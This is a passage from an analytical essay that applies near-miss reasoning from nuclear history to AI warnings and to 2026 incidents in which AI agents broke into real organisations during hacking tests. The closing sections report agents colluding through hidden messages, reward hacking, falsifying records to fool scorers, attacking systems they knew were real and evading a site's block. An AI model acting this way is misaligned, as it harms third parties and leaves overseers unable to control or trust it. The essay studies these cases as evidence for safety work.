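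The Cuban crisis supports this concern about overconfidence. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how early accounts, many by Kennedy's own advisers, credited the peaceful outcome to brilliant management. Later research found miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and good luck. Kennedy's officials also concluded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba because Kennedy had seemed weak. According to *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000), later Soviet evidence suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared an invasion. By the time this evidence emerged, the mistaken lesson had influenced other American decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam.

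Both sides may be right about the facts they emphasise. Even if prudent people made each incident unlikely to end in war, enough incidents could still add up to a large risk. To estimate that total risk, we need to know how many incidents there were and how dangerous each one was. Judging the danger case by case is unreliable, since Tetlock found that experts' opinions about close calls depend heavily on the theories they already hold.

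### Counting near misses

Suppose that there were k incidents, and that each had the same probability q of ending in war. If they were independent, the chance of getting through all of them without a war is

(1 − q)^k.

The table uses 20 incidents, which is an arbitrary number, and 49, which is the length of Tertrais's list:

| Chance that each incident leads to war (q) | Chance of no war in 20 incidents | Chance of no war in 49 incidents |
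|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.002% |

The absence of war is strong evidence against the most alarming accounts. If each of 20 incidents had a 20% chance of causing a war, the chance of peace would have been about one in a hundred. Peace would be 31 times as likely if the chance per incident were 5% rather than 20%. But it would be only 2.3 times as likely at 1% as at 5%, so peace is weak evidence about which of those is correct.

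A small chance of war per incident (q) can still add up to a large total risk. If each of 49 incidents had a 1% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war would be 39%, even though someone could reasonably call each incident "not so close". For the total to be as low as 5%, the average incident would need a risk of about one in a thousand. Tertrais may well believe the risk was that low, but showing that each incident was not very close doesn't establish it.

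A longer list of near misses helps both sides. It means that there were more opportunities for war, but since none of them led to war, it also suggests that each was less dangerous. Laplace's rule, 1/(n + 2) after n safe trials, shows how these effects balance. Take the 40 years from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 to the fall of the Berlin Wall:

| Incidents in 40 years | Estimated chance that the next one leads to war | Incidents per year | Estimated risk of war per year |
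|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 0.125 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.5 | 2.5% |

Multiplying the number of incidents by 20 raises the estimated annual risk only from 1.8% to 2.5%. Both percentages are high mainly because of the rule's starting assumption. If we know only how many incidents there were and that none led to war, we learn little more than we would from 40 years of peace alone.

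This affects how useful it is to search the archives for more close calls. Bennett points out that the known cases are incomplete because governments keep records secret, and hopes that a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk. The submarine commanders, for example, tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years. But more incidents won't establish a lower limit unless there is some evidence of how dangerous each one was, other than its safe ending.

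### How nuclear power regulators do it

To judge whether a safe record reflects low risk or good luck, nuclear power regulators study precursors, which are events that could have been the first part of a serious accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed them systematically since 1979.

Suppose that a storm cuts off a power station's electricity supply, which it needs to cool the reactor. It has two backup generators. One fails to start, but the other works, and nothing bad happens. Analysts take a model of the station that lists the ways in which an accident could develop. They mark the grid connection and the first generator as failed, since those really did fail, and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. If the second generator fails once in 50 attempts, and the operators would then have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of damage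 to the reactor core was

1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500.

The commission treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. This storm would be a significant precursor, although no one was hurt.

Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and have three events that each had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to an accident, and ten that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of accidents is 0.006 + 0.001 = 0.007, or one in about 143,000 years of reactor operation. Analysts don't have to assume that all the events were equally dangerous. They also don't need an accident to get this figure, because they can measure how often parts fail, for example by starting many generators.

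A 1977 event at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio shows how regulators can miss a warning if they record a near miss only as a safe outcome. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was close to full power. The operators made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted.

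Goldsboro is the nuclear-weapons case that best suits this method, because a switch prevented the explosion, and engineers can put similar switches through simulated crashes and count how many fail. In the late 1960s a review adopted the standard that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in the arsenal should be no more than one in a million per year. But in the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers found that they could not calculate how unsafe the weapons were in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the weapons gradually, since no accidental explosion had happened so far.

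The safe record could not justify that confidence. The new type of weapon that worried the engineers had been in service for roughly 18 years. If the true risk was 5% a year, which is 50,000 times the standard, the chance of getting through 18 years without an explosion was still 40%. The officials would have needed about three million safe years to favour "no risk" over a risk of one in a million per year by 20 to 1.

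### When the incidents are not alike

War is harder to analyse than a power station because some of the barriers are people. Engineers can start a generator repeatedly to measure how often it fails, but nobody can repeat Savitsky's encounter with the searchlights to count how often he orders the torpedo. Estimates of q therefore depend on judgement, and Podvig and Blair judge Petrov's alarm differently. If Podvig is right about Soviet plans, a false alarm alone had almost no chance of starting a war, but the chance may have been considerable if Blair is right.

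Averaging such opinions before doing the arithmetic gives the wrong answer. Suppose we consider two theories equally likely, one that false alarms never lead to war and the other that each has a 20% chance of leading to war. The average is 10%, and 20 incidents at 10% each would leave a 12% chance of peace. But the correct chance of peace is 51%, because peace is certain under the first theory. After 20 safe incidents we should be almost 99% confident in that theory, as long as all 20 tested it.

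Nuclear near misses may not all have carried the same risk. False alarms in calm periods mostly test how people behave when they have good reason to doubt the alarm. Suppose that 18 of 20 incidents happened in calm periods, with a 0.1% risk of war each, and two happened during crises, with a 30% risk each. The chance of no war would then be 48%, so peace would not be surprising. Someone who pooled all 20 incidents and applied Laplace's rule would estimate a 4.5% risk of war from the next one, which would be much too high for a calm period and much too low for a crisis.

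The incidents are not independent either. Between October 1979 and June 1980, American warning systems produced at least five false alarms. In the first, a radar in Oregon mistook a space object for a submarine-launched missile, as the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* shows. The last two, on 3 and 6 June, had the same cause, and the second happened while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault behind the first. The second was therefore not an independent test of how officers respond to a false alarm, because they had seen the same error three days before. According to a memo published by the National Security Archive, NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays.

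Organisations also learn, so older incidents are a poor guide to later ones. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a US government audit, says that NORAD built a separate site for testing software so that simulated attacks could no longer get into the live system. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using an extra satellite that viewed the American missile fields from another angle, so that clouds could not cause a false alarm from both angles at once. These repairs should have made the same errors less likely, but they would not have helped with an error nobody had seen yet, which Brown warned Carter to expect.

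### One minute, one switch

People usually describe near misses by how little time was left or how few barriers remained. Neither is a probability.

On an ordinary two-lane road, a driver passes within a couple of metres of oncoming cars hundreds of times a week. A small turn of the wheel would kill her each time, but she is very unlikely to make one. Brzezinski's one-minute margin is similar. If no missiles are coming, the other sensors will keep showing nothing, and somebody who checks them is likely to report this within minutes. The call to cancel the alarm may therefore have been almost certain to come in time. If it had come one minute later, Brzezinski would have woken the president, who would still have had a few minutes to decide and could have heard the same correction. The same one-minute margin would be much more alarming if the officers had been confused and had checked the sensors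 only by chance.

Counting barriers has a similar fault, because barriers differ in strength. One switch that fails once in 10,000 crashes is much better protection than three devices that each fail half the time, since all three would fail in one crash out of eight even if they failed independently. Barriers may also fail together. When the bomber broke up at Goldsboro, the breakup pulled pins and started mechanisms all at once, so one accident could defeat several safeguards, and the bomb's four barriers may not have been separate in such a crash. The three device failures that Jones counted may therefore have been more likely than one in a million, which would be their combined probability if each device failed independently in 1 crash out of 100.

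The second bomb shows that a single indicator can mislead. According to the archive's account, the first bomb came closer to exploding, because the second had no high-voltage power and its contacts were broken. Anyone who found the second bomb in the field might have thought the opposite, because its switch was at "armed" and the first bomb's was at "safe".

Some of the most serious risks may not have produced a near miss. In the 1970s Sandia's engineers identified four types of weapon that needed urgent review because an accident might set them off. Some weapons had been on alert for years, but nobody would have listed a day without a fire or a crash as a close call.

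## AI warnings that were followed by little harm

People who expect AI to be safe often point out that earlier systems also came with warnings and little harm followed. Three such warnings are now old enough to check. They were about the language model GPT-2, AI fakes in the 2024 elections, and chatbots that might help novices make viruses. None was about extinction, but in each case people can ask whether the risk was low, the precautions worked or the world was lucky. Anyone asking this also needs to check what the warners said, because critics often remember a stronger claim.

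### GPT-2 and its staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more, and about half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses that the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

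The warning included no probability or date. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to gain time for a discussion about how to publish such work.

It then released larger versions one at a time. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the scores come from a Cornell University survey on how credible people found each version's text:

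| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. By then, the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

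*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage and which had declined by mid-May 2019. The people discussing it showed little understanding of the technology. The paper concludes that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

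This search could easily have missed skilled attackers, as OpenAI acknowledged. GPT-2's text was also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of it, but even a small rate of false alarms would have made the results misleading. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then among 10,000 posts, 100 of them by GPT-2, it would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a usable detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. A small campaign might therefore have gone unnoticed, although a flood of fakes would have been obvious.

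Two studies also found evidence that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In the other study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen which of the model's articles to show them.

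### What happened when others built the same model

Other people could copy GPT-2, so there is some evidence about what happened without OpenAI's precaution. By August 2019 the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, but none had publicly released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Other developers held back their own largest models. So for the first six months OpenAI's caution spread to people who could have undone it, much as software patches protected firms that had done no Y2K work.

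Then students at Brown University released a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. Anybody could now use a similar model, and in November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. After November, OpenAI no longer withheld any version of the model, although it never released the full training data. If withholding the model had prevented the harm, the harm should have started about then.

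Five years later, Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also thought the misuses had so far been less significant than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use, people churning out low-grade text to make money online, was not on the list.

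Low risk is the best explanation for why GPT-2 did little harm. OpenAI hoped that delaying the full model for nine months would give people time to adapt, and some of that benefit could have lasted beyond its release in November 2019. But detection of generated text was still unreliable by then, so it is hard to name a defence that the delay produced. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't much use to spammers. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing messages out of it still took a lot of human supervision.

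The precaution may even have backfired. Clark suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply released the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. He also roughly estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024. With costs falling that fast, nobody could have restricted the technology for long.

Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when few organisations have comparable skills. Misuse spread only once people could use the technology through a simple website. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an easy public tool would be a substantial threat, though its timing was hard to predict. GPT-2's harmless release is therefore weak evidence about the safety of its successors. This is Scott Alexander's point about the rising dose, and later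 models did have some of the predicted effects.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" was in the press within weeks, and most people who remember the GPT-2 episode remember OpenAI saying it. The full headline of Robitzski (2019), *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*, ended with "to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, which urged the company to publish the model, attributed the phrase to media coverage, and IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* called the media's reaction overblown.

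Later accounts attributed the claim to OpenAI itself. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes the company as withholding its data and code and "saying it was too risky". In 2026 John Thickstun cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt OpenAI's report about AI agents that had turned to hacking. According to AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, he argues that when investors hear how dangerous a company's AI is, they also hear how powerful it is.

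Retelling OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as "too dangerous" changes how much a harmless release should count against the company. Suppose OpenAI privately gave a 10% chance that the release would cause serious harm, while a critic gave 1%. A harmless release would then favor the critic's forecast by only 1.1 to 1. If "too dangerous" means 90%, it would favor the critic's by 9.9 to 1. Since OpenAI gave no number and said it was unsure, critics who rely on the headline overstate the evidence against it.

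Thickstun's point about motive doesn't depend on the wording. A company that gains from sounding powerful deserves some suspicion, and some researchers dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt (MIT Technology Review, 2019). But GPT-2 would have been equally harmless whether or not OpenAI was sincere, so the outcome is not evidence about OpenAI's motive.

The digital rights group EFF made a better criticism that same month when it said OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. Clark later agreed in part. OpenAI had tested how readers responded to synthetic news, but it had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

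### Fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the "most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". After the American election, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan quoted this warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They had predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", and thought events had supported their prediction.

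The Forum's ranking covered misinformation of every kind. The Forum said only that AI was making the problem worse, with consequences that could be serious, and it did not predict an apocalypse. Evidence that AI played a small part in 2024 counts more against its claim about AI than against the ranking.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read out messages he had typed. They estimated that producing something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases.

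Fakes made without AI were much more common. One was a speech by Kamala Harris, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. In the American election the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated ones, and in Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact, in *Not the AI election*, that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories before the American vote, about people eating pets and about the government's hurricane relief. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, he also said that the study of 78 cases matched his own analysis, since people share such material largely as a social signal.

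These lists contain only the fakes that somebody noticed, and the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their low total may partly reflect gaps. However, a separate German Marshall Fund list, started in September 2023, has only 133 entries.

The cost comparison also has a weakness. The man who faked President Biden's voice for a call telling New Hampshire residents not to vote said it took him 20 minutes and $1. At that price, $10,000 would buy 10,000 recordings, but at $300 each it would buy only 33. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the hard part is getting people to see a fake and believe it, which AI does not make cheaper. Most people who believe one already agree with its message. This would explain why cheap fakes work so well, though they note that the explanation applies best to polarised countries with close races.

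### Did precautions keep the fakes down?

Defenders of the warnings can point to many precautions. In February 2024, large technology companies signed a voluntary accord to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In the last stages of the American election, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about it. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted 20 states with laws on AI-generated election misinformation, 15 of them enacted in 2024. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. According to PolitiFact, the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

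The penalties may well have deterred imitators. But the rules against deceptive robocalls were already years old, and the authorities enforce them whether or not a caller uses AI. How to judge this case therefore depends on whether those rules count as a special precaution or as ordinary law.

The companies' limits on their own products are easier to judge, because not every developer had them. Perplexity let its chatbot keep answering election questions. Meta had released LLaMA in 2023 in a form people could run on their own computers, and journalists had reported fears of a flood of fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan saw no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA, or any other language model, to persuade voters on a large scale. This resembles the evidence from the GPT-2 replications and suggests that the restrictions on other chatbots were not what kept the elections safe.

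The prevalence of fakes made without AI is harder to interpret. Forgers may have had little need for AI, or precautions against AI may have driven them to other methods. If the second explanation is right, the precautions reduced AI fakes but did little to achieve their purpose, which was to reduce deception.

A count of fakes also doesn't measure their effect on voters. If researchers showed a fake to 1,000 people and compared their voting intentions with those of 1,000 people who hadn't seen it, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, assuming opinion was evenly split. To detect a shift of half a point, which could decide a close election, the researchers would need about 77,000 people in each group. Fakes can also do harm without changing votes. Daniel Schiff, who studies deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they had stirred up partisan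 hostility "seemingly quite effectively".

So the 2024 elections are good evidence against the fear of an overwhelming wave of AI fakes, and low risk is again the best explanation for why that wave didn't come, but the elections are weak evidence about whether fakes had small effects. *Don't Panic Yet*, another study from the Knight Institute, argues that exaggerated alarm can also do harm by distracting from other problems, encouraging bad policy and lowering people's trust in democracy, which is one of the harms people feared from AI fakes.

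As with GPT-2, the harm may only have come later than people expected. In April 2026, The American Prospect published *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*. In it, Sarah Kreps, the Cornell political scientist who had studied the credibility of GPT-2's articles, said legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems", and Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted the platforms to renew their 2024 commitments. Kapoor and Narayanan expected more fakes to make little difference, since they would compete for the attention of the same partisans. That argument is a better reason to think the risk stays level as AI improves than the safe elections alone. But an increase in fakes would not show which side is right, because both could expect one.

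### A trial with novice biologists

The third warning is that AI could help people without training to acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Waiting to see whether anyone makes a biological weapon would be a terrible test, and a decade without one would not show whether AI had been useless to attackers or nobody had tried. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the claim directly.

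The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

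The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters had expected about 21 successes with AI and nine without it. Both estimates were too high, but the estimate for the AI group was off by much more.

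Nine successes are too few to show much about AI's effect. If AI doubled a novice's odds of success, about six of the nine should have come from the AI group, but four did. A split of four to five is only about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the odds. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

After seeing the data, the researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 steps. But the AI models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

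Such a trial can distinguish low risk from effective precaution, which the other two cases can't. The researchers used models without the safety classifiers, the filters that are supposed to block dangerous requests. The small benefit therefore suggests that these models had little to offer most novices, whereas with the filters on, it might only have shown that the filters worked. Luck is also a minor concern, because random assignment and a comparison group let the researchers calculate how much chance could have affected the result.

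People can exaggerate this result too. Hong and colleagues report the concern that AI "may help" novices, and a benefit of 1.4 times is compatible with that. The trial mostly rules out a very large benefit for the average novice. It did not test how much AI helps with obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, or how much it helps people who already have training. It also did not measure how many people would try. More of the participants with AI started the tasks, and if something similar happened outside the laboratory, AI could raise the risk by encouraging more attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

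The result may also be out of date. The study used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. They report that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, which was one of the participants' main obstacles.

Researchers can run the trial again with newer models, which isn't possible with an election or an AI transition. They could add a third group that uses the same models with the filters on, which would show how much of the risk the filters remove. If success is as rare as it was in 2025, they would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

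## AI incidents of 2026 as near misses

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations without anyone intending it. (An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and work through a task by itself.) The damage was limited. If the AI transition proves safe, these incidents will be part of the evidence about why, and people will probably argue over them as they do over Petrov and B-59.

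Most of the known cases happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off filters and monitoring that protect the public product and rely on a sealed test environment instead. The incidents therefore show how models behave with few safeguards and how well the test environment contains them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

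Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its internal network (*Security incident disclosure*). The company said it did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

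The agents had been taking a hacking test and were supposed to work alone, but many found a way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how OpenAI scored the test. Many had tasks that were impossible, and they believed the scorer would reject the answers they had already obtained by cheating. They were wrong about that, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in did not improve their scores.

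OpenAI missed several chances to prevent it. An agent left the first message in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI's technical report says staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe out the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way to communicate.

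OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and METR does not know why. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the scoring. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI's own security alarm came on 19 July, in response to a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's network. The company began shutting down the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face the following day.

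Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI. But when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them, because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to break-ins at three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that ran the tests.

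Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned earlier that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The public registry's automatic security removed the package after about an hour.
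- An experimental model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed a password in one case and found login details online in the other two. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

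Some retellings already leave out these differences. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop when it realised it was accessing real companies. That is true of Opus 4.7 but not of the experimental model.

### Cases found by outsiders and later reviews

The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) describes them as unauthorised actions on the live internet, and *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) names the models as Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

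The institute's ten runs in 122 is about 1 in 12, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, but they aren't a fair comparison of how the agents behaved because the two organisations counted differently. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how often a path was actually open. It also counted only break-ins at real organisations, whereas the institute counted unauthorised actions more generally.

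More cases emerged in the autumn. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even by telling it that it was dealing with real people. In July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In May and June, agents tried to hack a Canadian government site. The research group Transluce found the attempts consistent with activity by OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently link them to those agents.

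*OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, from the Romanian news site Financiarul, covers four incidents from June that OpenAI reported in October. In one, a model that had been asked to find public information downloaded 147,451 rows of an organisation's private data and did not tell the testers. In another, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital data, and the model kept trying until it got around the block. In a third, a model bought something with money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet.

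### What stopped the agents

| Incident | What ended it | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Many runs stopped for an unknown reason, then Hugging Face cut off access | Luck, and Hugging Face's own precautions |
| Attack on OpenAI's network | OpenAI's alarm, after agents had gained control of a research system | Effective precaution, weakly |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Nobody intervened | Luck, or low risk if its aims were reliably narrow |
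| Mythos 5's software package | The registry's automatic security | Low risk or effective precaution |
| Anthropic's experimental model | The model stopped itself | Low risk or effective precaution |
| Gemini, three companies | The model stopped itself, according to Google | Low risk or effective precaution |
| Mythos 5 and the software maintainer | Associated Press does not say | None |
| False police tip | The website marked it as spam | Low risk |
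| Canadian government site | The attempts were too crude to work | Low risk from these agents only |
| Hospital data | Nothing, since the model got what it was after | Luck, or low risk if its aims were reliably narrow |

If planned safeguards repeatedly stopped agents early, that would be good evidence of effective precaution. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July led to a shutdown, but only after the agents had done considerable damage to the company's own defences. The alarm on 27 June also worked, but people decided to let the test continue. A record of only whether each alarm sounded would omit both the damage and the decision to continue.

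When an outsider ends an incident, how much luck was involved depends largely on whether the same defence would work again. Software registries remove malware and websites filter spam every day, though people may disagree about whether such routine defences count as special precautions. Victims are less dependable. Neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in, so relying on victims to notice means relying partly on luck.

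A model that stops itself is more encouraging, because nobody else has to notice the problem. Gemini stopped all three times it realised that a target was real. If it stopped only half the time, the probability of this would be 1 in 8, so the record is eight times as likely if Gemini always stops, provided that the cases were independent and Google's account is complete. The record does not show why Gemini stops, which might be due to ordinary training alone or to Google's safety work. Anthropic's models had kept their safety training during the tests, and only the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but adds that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

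An attempt that failed because the AI lacked skill is the least reassuring about later systems. A better hacker might succeed with the same attempts on the Canadian site, which is the problem Scott Alexander illustrates with a rising dose.

In several cases nothing stopped the model, and the harm stayed small because the model was only trying to get something small, such as a test answer or a table of hospital beds. If training reliably produces such narrow aims, that is a form of low risk. In its own incidents, Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The Hugging Face case is less reassuring because the agents' aims, though still modest, went beyond the tasks OpenAI had set. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another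 agent posted "GO". OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes.

### Precursors or correctable failures

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. She was giving her personal view in a post for Planned Obsolescence. On this reading, the incidents are precursors, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. The agents escaped confinement, divided up the work and carried on although some recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Of 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A takeover would require much more ability and a much more harmful goal, but it could begin the same way.

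Later warnings may be harder to see, partly because the agents were learning to falsify the records of what they did. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated attempts.

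Anthropic describes its own incidents more mildly, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. It expressed "cautious optimism" that better controls and further alignment work can overcome this type of risk. Google also denied that Gemini had acted against its training. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons are old ones, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what each credential can unlock, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

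OpenAI's assessment supports both readings. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss of control is possible with today's models, but argues that safeguards it already had would have helped a great deal. In a test it built afterwards, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. If that figure holds up, it is good evidence that precautions are effective, because it compares behaviour with and without the safeguards.

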